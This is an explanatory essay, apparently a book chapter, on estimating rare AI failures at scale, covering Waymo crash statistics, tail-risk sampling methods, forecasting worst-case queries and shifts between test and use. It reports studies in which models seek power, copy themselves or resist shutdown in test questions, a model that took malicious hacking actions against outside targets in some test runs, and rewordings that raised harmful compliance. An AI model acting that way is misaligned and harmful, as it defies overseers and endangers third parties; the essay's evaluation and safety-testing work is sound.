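The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries, so there can have been at most about three fatal crashes, apart from any for which it still lacks a police report. If there were none, the 95% bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100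 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. If there were three, the bound on fatal crashes would be about 2.9 per 100 million miles.

A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since many of the same crashes cause both. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it took the place of the other driver. But injury counts could miss a fault that very rarely causes a crash and usually kills someone when it does.

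The miles also come from many versions of the software and several kinds of vehicle. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told *Fortune* these constant changes make firm conclusions difficult. Waymo responds to such concerns by saying that pooling is common in vehicle safety research and that splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. Both points are fair. The total is good evidence about the average Waymo car of recent years, and that average leans towards recent versions because mileage has grown so fast.

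There is less evidence about any single version. Suppose one stays in service for four weeks and covers 16 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about 3.4 serious crashes and 0.17 deaths. Four weeks without a serious crash would therefore be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the version's serious crash rate is no higher than theirs, but the absence of deaths would be almost no evidence about its death rate.

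Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with no appreciable snowfall. Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025, and a year later the state barred its driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and that another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions, but the cars kept entering construction zones. These incidents don't contradict the surface-street results, but those results can't bound the failure rate on freeways.

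Nearly all of the mileage came after the public began using the cars. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, and in February 2023 it reported on its first million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2023). Even with no deaths, a million miles would have put the upper bound at 300 deaths per 100 million miles, 275 times the human rate. Waymo therefore had too few driverless miles in 2020 to show that its cars' death rate was close to the human rate. Waymo describes its crash statistics as a retrospective check, and says it uses separate tests and a written safety case to decide whether each new version is ready.

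## Rare failures when a system is used billions of times

Waymo's cars took years to cover 271 million miles without a human driver. A chat model that answers a billion queries a day answers 271 million in six and a half hours, so it can fail on its first day in ways too rare for any practical test to have shown.

### The arithmetic of scale

Let p be the probability that one query ends in a failure, and n the number of queries. If the queries fail independently, then

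expected number of failures = n × p

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query and answers a million queries, the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The expected number is higher because the model sometimes fails more than once. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* treats the two quantities as equal in this case, but they are close only when the expected number of failures is well below one. After three million queries, the chance of at least one failure reaches 95%, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three.

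The table compares one person, who sends ten queries a day, with the whole service.

| Failure probability per query | One user's chance of a failure in a year | Expected failures per day, whole service | Chance of at least one that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 270 | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 27,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 270,000 | 1 | 63% |
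| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |

A user can sensibly ignore a fault that has a 1 in 27,000 chance of affecting them in a year, but the company that runs the service should expect that fault ten times a day. Even the failure in the last row is almost certain to happen to somebody within a year.

The number of failures can also rise when the model stays the same. IT之家 reports that ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in two months, reaching 1.2 billion. If the failure rate and the number of messages per user stayed the same, there were a fifth more failures per week at the end of those two months than at the start.

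Tests with realistic conversations can't measure the rarest failures. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's replays of past conversations could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a system handled a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur almost 5,000 times a day.

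### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A language model's failure can be rare because few people send the input that triggers it, or because the model seldom gives the bad answer to an input that many people send. The overall failure rate is the sum of D(c) × f(c) over all cases c, where D(c) is the case's share of use and f(c) is the model's chance of failing on it. A tiny D(c) and a tiny f(c) can therefore produce the same total. A chat model that receives a billion queries a day fails about 1,000 times a day if one query in a million always fails, or if every query has a one-in-a-million chance of failing.

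Conversations with people in a mental health crisis are rare inputs. The Decoder reported OpenAI's rough estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. A random sample of 10,000 users would include about seven with signs of psychosis or mania. If the model responded badly to 1% of people in this group, it would have a 93% chance of handling all seven well, but would still fail about 5,600 people a week. Testers who know about this group can write extra prompts for it, which takes much less work than enlarging the random sample.

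Testing more prompts helps less with rare outputs, because a model that answers a prompt well once may still answer the same prompt badly later. A person who wants a forbidden answer can therefore keep repeating the question. If the model gives that answer once in 10,000 times on average, someone who asks 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once.

A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because it appears in few of the answers to a given prompt. Results about one kind of rarity may not apply to the other. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri note that Jones and colleagues' forecasts for unseen queries may reflect differences between prompts more than randomness in the answers to any one prompt.

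### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured rare outputs directly in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 harmful requests from the public test set StrongREJECT and used no jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Five fairly small open models, all trained to behave safely, first gave one "greedy" answer to each request, always choosing the most probable next token. Each model then gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to every request. A separate model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a grade of 0.75 or more as harmful.

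| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B failed on one of 313 requests when it answered each request once, and on 56 when it answered each 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples because it gave harmful answers to fewer requests, but it gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled more than about 1,000 times.

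The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the share of answers that were harmful. Because one flagged answer is enough for a request to count, the result is sensitive to mistakes by the grader. If the grader wrongly flagged an average of one refusal in 10,000, a request that the model always refused would still have a 63% chance of counting. False alarms on plain refusals must be much rarer than that, because the grader flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's roughly 2.6 million answers to the other 257 requests. Borderline answers are a more likely source of error.

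### Estimating a rare probability from a few hundred answers

Ten thousand answers per request is too many for routine testing, and a few hundred ordinary samples reveal little about rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in 10,000 times, a sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ordinary estimate of a sufficiently rare event's probability will almost certainly be zero.

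Importance sampling avoids this by drawing answers from a substitute model that produces the event often, then correcting for the substitution. Let m(x) be the probability that the model under test gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the substitute gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The probability of a harmful answer is

P = Σ m(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [m(x) / q(x)] × h(x), summed over all answers x.

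The second sum is an average over the substitute's answers, so testers can estimate it from k of them, x₁ to x_k:

P ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × m(x_i) / q(x_i).

Suppose the model's true rate of harmful answers is one in 10,000, and half of the substitute's answers are harmful. A sample of 500 answers from the substitute then contains about 250 harmful ones. If the substitute is 5,000 times as likely as the model to give each of these answers, each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is 250 / 5,000 / 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

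Angell and colleagues made each substitute by identifying a direction in the original model's internal activations that is associated with refusing, and partly removing it. To keep the substitute close to the original, they could blend the two models' probabilities, or have the altered model write only the opening of an answer and the original finish it. The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions.

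This saving made the rewriting experiment practical, with 25 new versions of each of 309 requests. None of the rewrites was meant to trick the models. The estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million when it was asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when it was asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread".

The worst of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, but ordinary sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewrites.

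The smallest estimates deserve less trust. The researchers put one of Phi-4's probabilities at five in a trillion, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary sampling could check estimates only down to about one in 10,000. An estimate will usually be too low if the substitute rarely gives some kinds of harmful answer that the original could give, because a small sample will probably miss those answers, even though each would have an enormous weight in the sum.

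Yang and colleagues trained their substitutes to produce the rare event, and tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Most were simple, such as the appearance of a particular token, so the researchers could calculate accurate reference values. For token events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. On the small model GPT-2, with 128 answers per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but nobody has shown that the method works as well for a subtle harmful act.

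Two other methods aim to avoid the unstable weights. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They pause partly written answers, make more copies of those that seem to be heading towards the event, and adjust the weights to match. Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies with harmful requests, and extend the trend to the original. In their test on Qwen 3 4B, this matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers, though they warn that the trend may not hold elsewhere.

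All these methods require access to a model's weights or internal probabilities, which outside testers of commercial models often lack. They also estimate the risk for a prompt the testers already have, so they can't reveal a dangerous input that nobody thought to try.

### Why the average failure rate can hide most of the harm

A failure rate counts a spelling mistake and a deleted database equally. Expected harm multiplies the probability of each kind of failure by the damage it does. Suppose the chat model can also operate a company's computers, and has three kinds of failure with these invented costs:

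| Failure | Probability per query | Cost of each | Failures per day | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail in an answer | 1 in 1,000 | $0.10 | 1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Wrong payment | 1 in a million | $100 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Deleted database | 1 in 100 million | $100,000 | 10 | $1,000,000 |

The ten deleted databases are about one in 100,000 of the day's failures but account for 83% of the cost. Preventing these deletions would remove most of the cost and leave the failure rate at 0.1%. Halving the number of wrong details would almost halve the failure rate but reduce the expected cost by only 4%.

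A test of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of including a deletion. If it includes none, the zero-failure bound for deletions is 3 in 10,000. At $100,000 per deletion, the expected cost could be as high as $30 per query, or $30 billion a day, which is 30,000 times the true figure. Testers therefore need a much lower bound for severe failures than for trivial ones, and a single bound for all failures doesn't provide it.

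Experience after release can mislead in the same way. At a billion queries a day, a failure that costs $100 million and occurs once in 100 billion queries also has an expected cost of $1 million a day. It happens about once every 100 days, so the service has a 74% chance of getting through its first month without one.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Ten thousand copies of a chat model are less varied than ten thousand doctors, who have different training and habits and make different mistakes. The copies all have the same weights (the numbers the model learned in training), so they have the same probability of failing on any given input. When an event makes a troublesome input common, all the copies start to receive it at once.

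Suppose a fault causes ten failures a day on average. If the failures are independent, more than 99% of days have between one and 20 failures. But suppose the fault appears only when a popular website changes its layout, which happens on one day in 1,000, and then causes 10,000 failures. The average is still ten a day, because the expected number of failures is the number of uses, n, times the chance that each one fails, p, whether or not failures are independent. The formula for the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)^n, does require independence. It gives 99.995% for a given day, but the actual chance is 0.1%, and a month-long trial has a 97% chance of seeing no failures.

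Clustered failures can also do more damage than the same number spread out. Support staff who can repair 100 failures a day will keep up with ten a day, but they would need 100 days to repair 10,000 that happened at once.

Having a second copy of a model answer the same question can catch random errors, but not errors that the question reliably causes, because both copies have the same weights. If the model gets every question wrong 1% of the time at random, both copies will be wrong only 0.01% of the time. If it always gets the same 1% of questions wrong, both copies will get all of those questions wrong.

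Calculator hacking, the browser misuse that Williams and colleagues traced to GPT-5.1, shows how a new fault can arrive with one model version and reach all its users. The argument that failures bunch together on particular days rests on the copies' shared weights, not on this example. Shared weights also mean that developers can fix every copy by fixing the weights once. Separately, agents that exchange messages can pass failures to one another.

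### When rare failures are tolerable

A company could object that a thousand failures in a billion answers is an excellent record, and that people tolerate far worse from other products. This is reasonable when each failure is small and somebody can correct it. If users notice badly formatted tables and fix each one in ten seconds, fixing a thousand a day takes less than three hours in total. The total harm is proportional to n × p, and the company can weigh it against the benefit of the other answers.

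However, somebody has to notice the failure. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown misbehaviour from the way users respond. But a user who believes a confident but wrong answer may give no sign of a problem.

Correcting a model also does not undo the harm it has already caused. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with mental health experts reduced inadequate responses by 65% to 80%. This large improvement still leaves 20% to 35% of the original number, and it came too late for people who had already received bad responses.

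The objection fails when a single failure can cause most of the harm. If the model gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, fixing the model the next day won't undo the disclosure. The relevant measure is then the chance of at least one failure. At a billion queries a day, that chance reaches 95% within a month if the probability of failure is one in 10 billion per query. To keep the chance below 1% for a year, the probability per query would have to be below about one in 36 trillion. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence by ordinary testing would take about 110 trillion tests without a failure, or about 300 years at a billion tests a day.

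## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the tests

Testers who record only passes and fails lose information about how likely the model was to fail. Suppose the chat model refuses two harmful requests, but would comply with the first once in 30 attempts and with the second once in a trillion. Both refusals count as passes, even though the first request is much more likely to produce a failure in use.

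Jones and colleagues use such near misses to forecast how a model will behave over far more queries than anyone tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that replaying past conversations, as OpenAI does, gives less precise estimates for the rarest events.

### From near misses to a forecast

The testers first measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test, meaning the chance that the query makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour. They convert each p to a score:

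score = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p. It is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, 0.4 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 99%.

Next, the testers keep the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score has a rarity of roughly one in 1,000, and the tenth highest roughly one in 100. The testers plot these ten scores against the logarithm of their rarity, fit a straight line, and extend it to the number of queries they expect in use. They convert a score on the line back into a probability with the formula p = e^(−e^(−score)).

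In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the last two from the extended line.

| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 44% |

The score rises by 0.7 each time the rarity increases tenfold. Extrapolating p directly would not have worked, because p grew 29-fold between the first two rows and another 29-fold increase would take it above 100%.

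The last row is a forecast of the "worst-query risk", the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries. By the same line, about one query in 170,000 would produce the behaviour at least half the time. If the line held for all queries, the average failure rate would be about one in 6,000. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would then have an 84% chance of passing, but 100,000 queries in use would produce about 17 failures.

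Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of cases above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises.

Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel family because of an analogy with training. The logarithm of a language model's prediction error tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a crude kind of optimisation, so the risk of that query might follow a similar line. This is an intuition rather than a proof, and the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

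### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments tested whether models would give instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries to extract these instructions. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance that the tested model would reply with a particular sentence containing the information, because they could calculate it in a single pass through the model without sampling any answers. They then repeatedly split the queries into a small evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 and a separate "deployment" set of 10,000 to 90,000, and used the first set to forecast the highest chance for any query in the second.

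Jones and colleagues compared their method with a simpler log-normal baseline, which assumes that the scores of all queries follow a bell curve. The baseline's forecast for the worst queries therefore depends largely on ordinary ones. They report average errors in powers of ten, which the table converts to factors.

| Forecast | Typical error, line through top ten | Typical error, log-normal baseline |
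|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous information | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability, dangerous information | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned choice | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

A forecast that is off by a factor of 50 can still be useful, because the probability of one exact sentence can vary over dozens of orders of magnitude. Most of the worst-query forecasts (72%) were within a factor of ten. The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low could lead a company to release an unsafe model. Forecasts from the line through the top ten scores were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

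A harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so the chance of one exact sentence is a poor estimate of the chance of getting useful instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. In some cases, no evaluation query produced the term more than half the time, but a deployment query did. The forecasts correctly put the worst deployment query above 50% in three-quarters of these cases.

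The last two rows of the table come from experiments on misaligned actions, in which nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to turn a general model into, say, a legal or medical assistant. Under each prompt, the model answered two-option questions that tested whether it would seek power, copy itself elsewhere, or resist a temporary shutdown for necessary updates. The elicitation probability was the chance that it chose the misaligned option.

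For single questions, the forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the evaluation set had pushed the probability above 50%, the average error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers also caution that a model's answers to short invented questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

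### What the method takes for granted

Above all, Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They hope that past queries will often resemble future ones, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and people find new uses for it. Their experiments varied only the number of queries.

They also never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Going from 10,000 test prompts to one day of a billion queries requires five. Jones and colleagues argue correctly that this is only a little further along a logarithmic plot, but a small error in the slope causes a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extended. If the score in the invented example rose by 0.5 per tenfold increase in rarity rather than 0.7, one query in 1.4 million would reach a probability of 50%, not one in 170,000. With only ten points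 on the line, the slope depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test.

One remedy is to keep forecasting after release. The developer could track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and use the line to estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. The forecast then starts from a much larger sample, drawn from actual use.

Better measurements of p would help too. The sampling method from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the computation needed to estimate the chance of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues used such estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. This was a much easier task, though, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and the random split put rewordings of the same requests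 in both.

### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically where these forecasts go wrong. When test and deployment queries come from one distribution, the error is approximately

forecast − actual = ranking noise + curvature − effect of a missing kind of query.

Ranking noise arises because the riskiest of 1,000 test queries is only roughly a one-in-1,000 query. There is an 18% chance that it is a one-in-5,000 query or rarer, in which case the line starts from the wrong place. This noise differs between models only in scale, and it tends to raise forecasts. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast for 100,000 queries equals what one should expect from about 460,000, even if the true scores lie on a perfectly straight line. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts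 were too low only a third of the time.

Whether and how the scores curve depends on the model. A straight-line forecast is too low if the scores rise ever more steeply towards the rarest queries, because the line ends up below them, and too high if the scores level off.

The third term applies when some dangerous kind of query is common enough to occur in use but too rare to have appeared in the test. The line then describes only the other queries, so the forecast can be far too low.

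Forecasts can be too low on real prompts as well as in theory. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on 85,601 user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. They used samples of 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability of failure on any single prompt in larger sets. Every model's median forecast was too low for some set sizes. At the set size with the largest error, the forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. In the Gemma 3 family, the factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

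These factors overstate the usual error, since each comes from the size at which that model's forecast did worst. The test sets were also less than half as large as the smallest that Jones and colleagues used. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 in deployment, the forecasts for some other WildChat measures, such as reply length, were instead too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that these scores level off as they approach a maximum. Because forecasts can err in either direction, a developer can't fix the method by adding a standard safety margin to every forecast.

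### Why no forecaster can see a missing kind of query

A better forecasting method could reduce the first two errors. Fitting the line to more scores usually reduces the noise, and a more flexible curve can follow a tail that bends, but neither change helps with the third error.

Suppose that one query in 10,000 is a harmful request written in an obscure cipher. Two models behave identically on all other queries, but the first refuses the requests in cipher and the second always complies. A random test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing no requests in cipher, while 100,000 queries in use will include about ten. If the test contains none, every measurement will be the same for both models, so any forecast based only on those measurements will also be the same for both, and badly wrong for at least one of them.

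If none of 1,000 queries is in cipher, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that cipher makes up less than 0.3% of use. Those queries give no information about how the model responds to cipher.

Correcting forecasts for past errors doesn't solve the problem, because the size of the error can change. Two deployments can have the same forecast even though only one contains a rare, dangerous kind of query. So even if every past forecast was ten times too low, multiplying the next one by ten may not correct it. Always predicting disaster would avoid forecasts that are too low, but it wouldn't separate safe models from dangerous ones.

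Ordinary queries often carry some information about the rare ones, but the argument assumes they carry none. If the worst query in use is a more persuasive version of an attack that nearly worked in the test, the near miss is good evidence, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that this is common when one process writes all the queries. Real attacks, however, tend to fall into distinct types. Testers who suspect the test is missing a type can add examples of it, though Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous even in a test.

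### Training models to fail predictably

The shape of the tail is a property of the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model rather than the forecaster. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the worst scores in the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error.

Without a safeguard, training can make the forecast accurate by making the model more likely to fail. In one trial, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk score.

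The researchers tested the method in a game in which a small language model has to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were highly optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The method cut the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60, which means the error itself fell by a factor of about eight. Training the model simply to leak less made the worst leaks rarer by about as much as the method did, but cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training for reward. After a simple correction to both sets of forecasts, the reduction was by a factor of 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training.

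Results on the toxic WildChat prompts were more modest. The first attempts damaged the models so badly that they answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence. A gentler version, which changes the model as little as possible, preserved its ordinary replies and cut the forecasts' squared error by a factor of 3.2. The forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

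This doesn't solve the problem of the cipher. The training sets contained the same kinds of rare attack as the later tests, only with different passwords, so the model had already learned from examples of attacks that the small test sets lacked. The forecast could still miss a kind of attack that was absent from the training too. Training on a risk score can also make the score misleading. The password score depended only on the first word of a reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later in the reply. The researchers checked for this with 8,064 full replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

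### Estimating a tiny probability directly

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often a random input triggers one particular output, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. In their setup, the model always chooses its most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the input. Jones and colleagues instead estimate how risky the worst of many queries will be, and Angell and colleagues estimate how often one fixed query produces a harmful answer.

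Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a target token in stages. It starts with a population of typical internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. It keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies and varies them, and repeats this until the token appears. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survive each stage. If one in ten survive each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion, even though no stage involves an event rarer than one in ten.

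Judging such estimates is surprisingly difficult. Some methods that search through actual inputs often find no trigger for the rarest tokens and return an estimate of exactly zero, to which two standard error measures assign an infinite penalty. Earlier researchers avoided this by adjusting the estimates with the help of the true probabilities, but testers of a real system wouldn't know those. Parulekar and Liu define the penalty for an estimate p, when the true probability is q, as

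penalty = ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrating over t from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The rule is "proper", meaning that an honest best estimate minimises the expected penalty. The exponent α determines how heavily the rule penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is 1.5 and ε is negligible, an estimate ten times too low receives the same penalty as one ten times too high. When α is 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times that for the high one.

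The choice of α changed which method did best. With equal penalties, Parulekar and Liu's method had the lowest error on two of three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more, an older method did best because it tends to overestimate. It splits recorded activations into two parts and recombines them as if the parts were independent. Parulekar and Liu conclude that someone auditing for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer the less accurate method. The same issue affects the earlier table, where a forecast 50 times too high gets the same error factor as one 50 times too low.

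These experiments were much simpler than a test of a chat model. The three models had one to four layers, and the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens rather than sentences. The researchers could check the estimates because earlier work had run the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs, among which a one-in-a-billion event would have occurred only about four times. Some of the activations the method generates may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits. Each estimate also applies only to the input distribution the testers specified, and nobody can specify in advance the distribution of everything users will type.

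## When conditions of use differ from conditions of test

Testers can't list everything that users will type, but they can sort inputs into broad conditions, such as short and long conversations, and estimate how common each is. A system may fail more often in use than in tests because users meet risky conditions more often than testers did. It may also behave differently in use than in tests under what looks like the same condition.

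### One system, two failure rates

Let T(c) be the share of the test distribution that falls under condition c, U(c) the share of the deployment distribution, and f(c) the failure rate within that condition. Then

r_test = Σ T(c) × f(c)

r_use = Σ U(c) × f(c), both summed over all conditions c.

Suppose a chat model never fails in short conversations, but in long ones it no longer reliably follows its safety instructions and fails on one query in ten.

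| Condition | Failure rate | Share of tests | Failures per 10,000 tests | Share of use | Failures per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 0% | 99% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Long conversation | 10% | 1% | 10 | 50% | 500 |
| All conversations | | 100% | 10 (0.1%) | 100% | 500 (5%) |

The company releases the model unchanged, and its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 5% only because long conversations are 50 times as common in use as in the tests.

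Testers who know both sets of shares can correct for the difference by measuring the failure rate in each condition and weighting it by U(c) instead of T(c). In a test of 10,000 queries, about 100 would come from long conversations, and about ten of those would fail. The testers would estimate a failure rate of 5% in use, give or take 3 percentage points. The margin is wide because the estimate depends almost entirely on those 100 queries. If all 10,000 queries had passed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.03% in the tests but only below 3% in long conversations, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5% in use.

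### How far a test result carries over

Often testers have only the overall failure rate and don't know which conditions the failures came from. They can still put an upper limit on the failure rate in use if they know how much the two mixes differ. One limit comes from dividing and multiplying each term by T(c):

r_use = Σ [U(c) / T(c)] × T(c) × f(c) ≤ M × r_test,

where M is the largest ratio U(c) / T(c) for any condition. In the example M is 50, so a test rate of 0.1% means a rate of at most 5% in use. That happens to be the true rate, because all the failures come from the condition with the largest ratio. If the model had failed on 0.1% of queries in both conditions, the rate in use would have been 0.1% and the limit 50 times too high.

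Another limit comes from subtracting the two rates:

r_use − r_test = Σ [U(c) − T(c)] × f(c) ≤ V,

where V is the sum of U(c) − T(c) over the conditions that are more common in use than in the tests. Statisticians call V the total variation distance. The limit holds because f(c) is never more than 1, so the worst possibility is that the system always fails in the conditions that the tests underrepresented. In the example V is 49%, which gives a limit of 49.1%.

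The ratio gives a much tighter limit than the difference here, but it can also give a much looser one. Suppose one kind of query makes up one in a million queries in testing and one in a thousand in use, and the rest of the mix barely changes. M is then 1,000, so a failure rate of 0.1% in testing gives a useless limit of 100%. V is only 0.1%, so the difference gives a limit of 0.2%. But the difference is no help with very low failure rates. To use it to show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers would have to know that the two mixes differ by less than one query in a million.

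When a condition occurs in use but never in the tests, M is infinite and the first limit is useless. V is at least as large as that condition's share of use. Suppose the company connects its chat model to email after testing, and 2% of queries then involve an inbox. If the rest of the mix stays the same,

r_use = 0.98 × r_test + 0.02 × f(email).

The tests don't measure f(email), so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The upper limit on the overall failure rate therefore can't fall below 2%, or 20 million failures a day at a billion queries, however many tests the model passes.

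Both limits also assume that f(c) is the same in the tests as in use. Whether that is true depends on how testers define the conditions. If every distinct prompt is its own condition, most future prompts never appeared in the tests, so M is infinite and V is close to 100%. The share of a broad condition such as "long conversation" is much easier to measure, but f(c) may then differ between the tests and use. For example, the long conversations in the tests may have twenty messages about homework, while those in use have two hundred messages about a failing marriage.

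Small details within a condition can greatly change the failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. A tester who used only the second wording would have measured a failure rate 30 times lower.

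### Replaying past conversations with a new model

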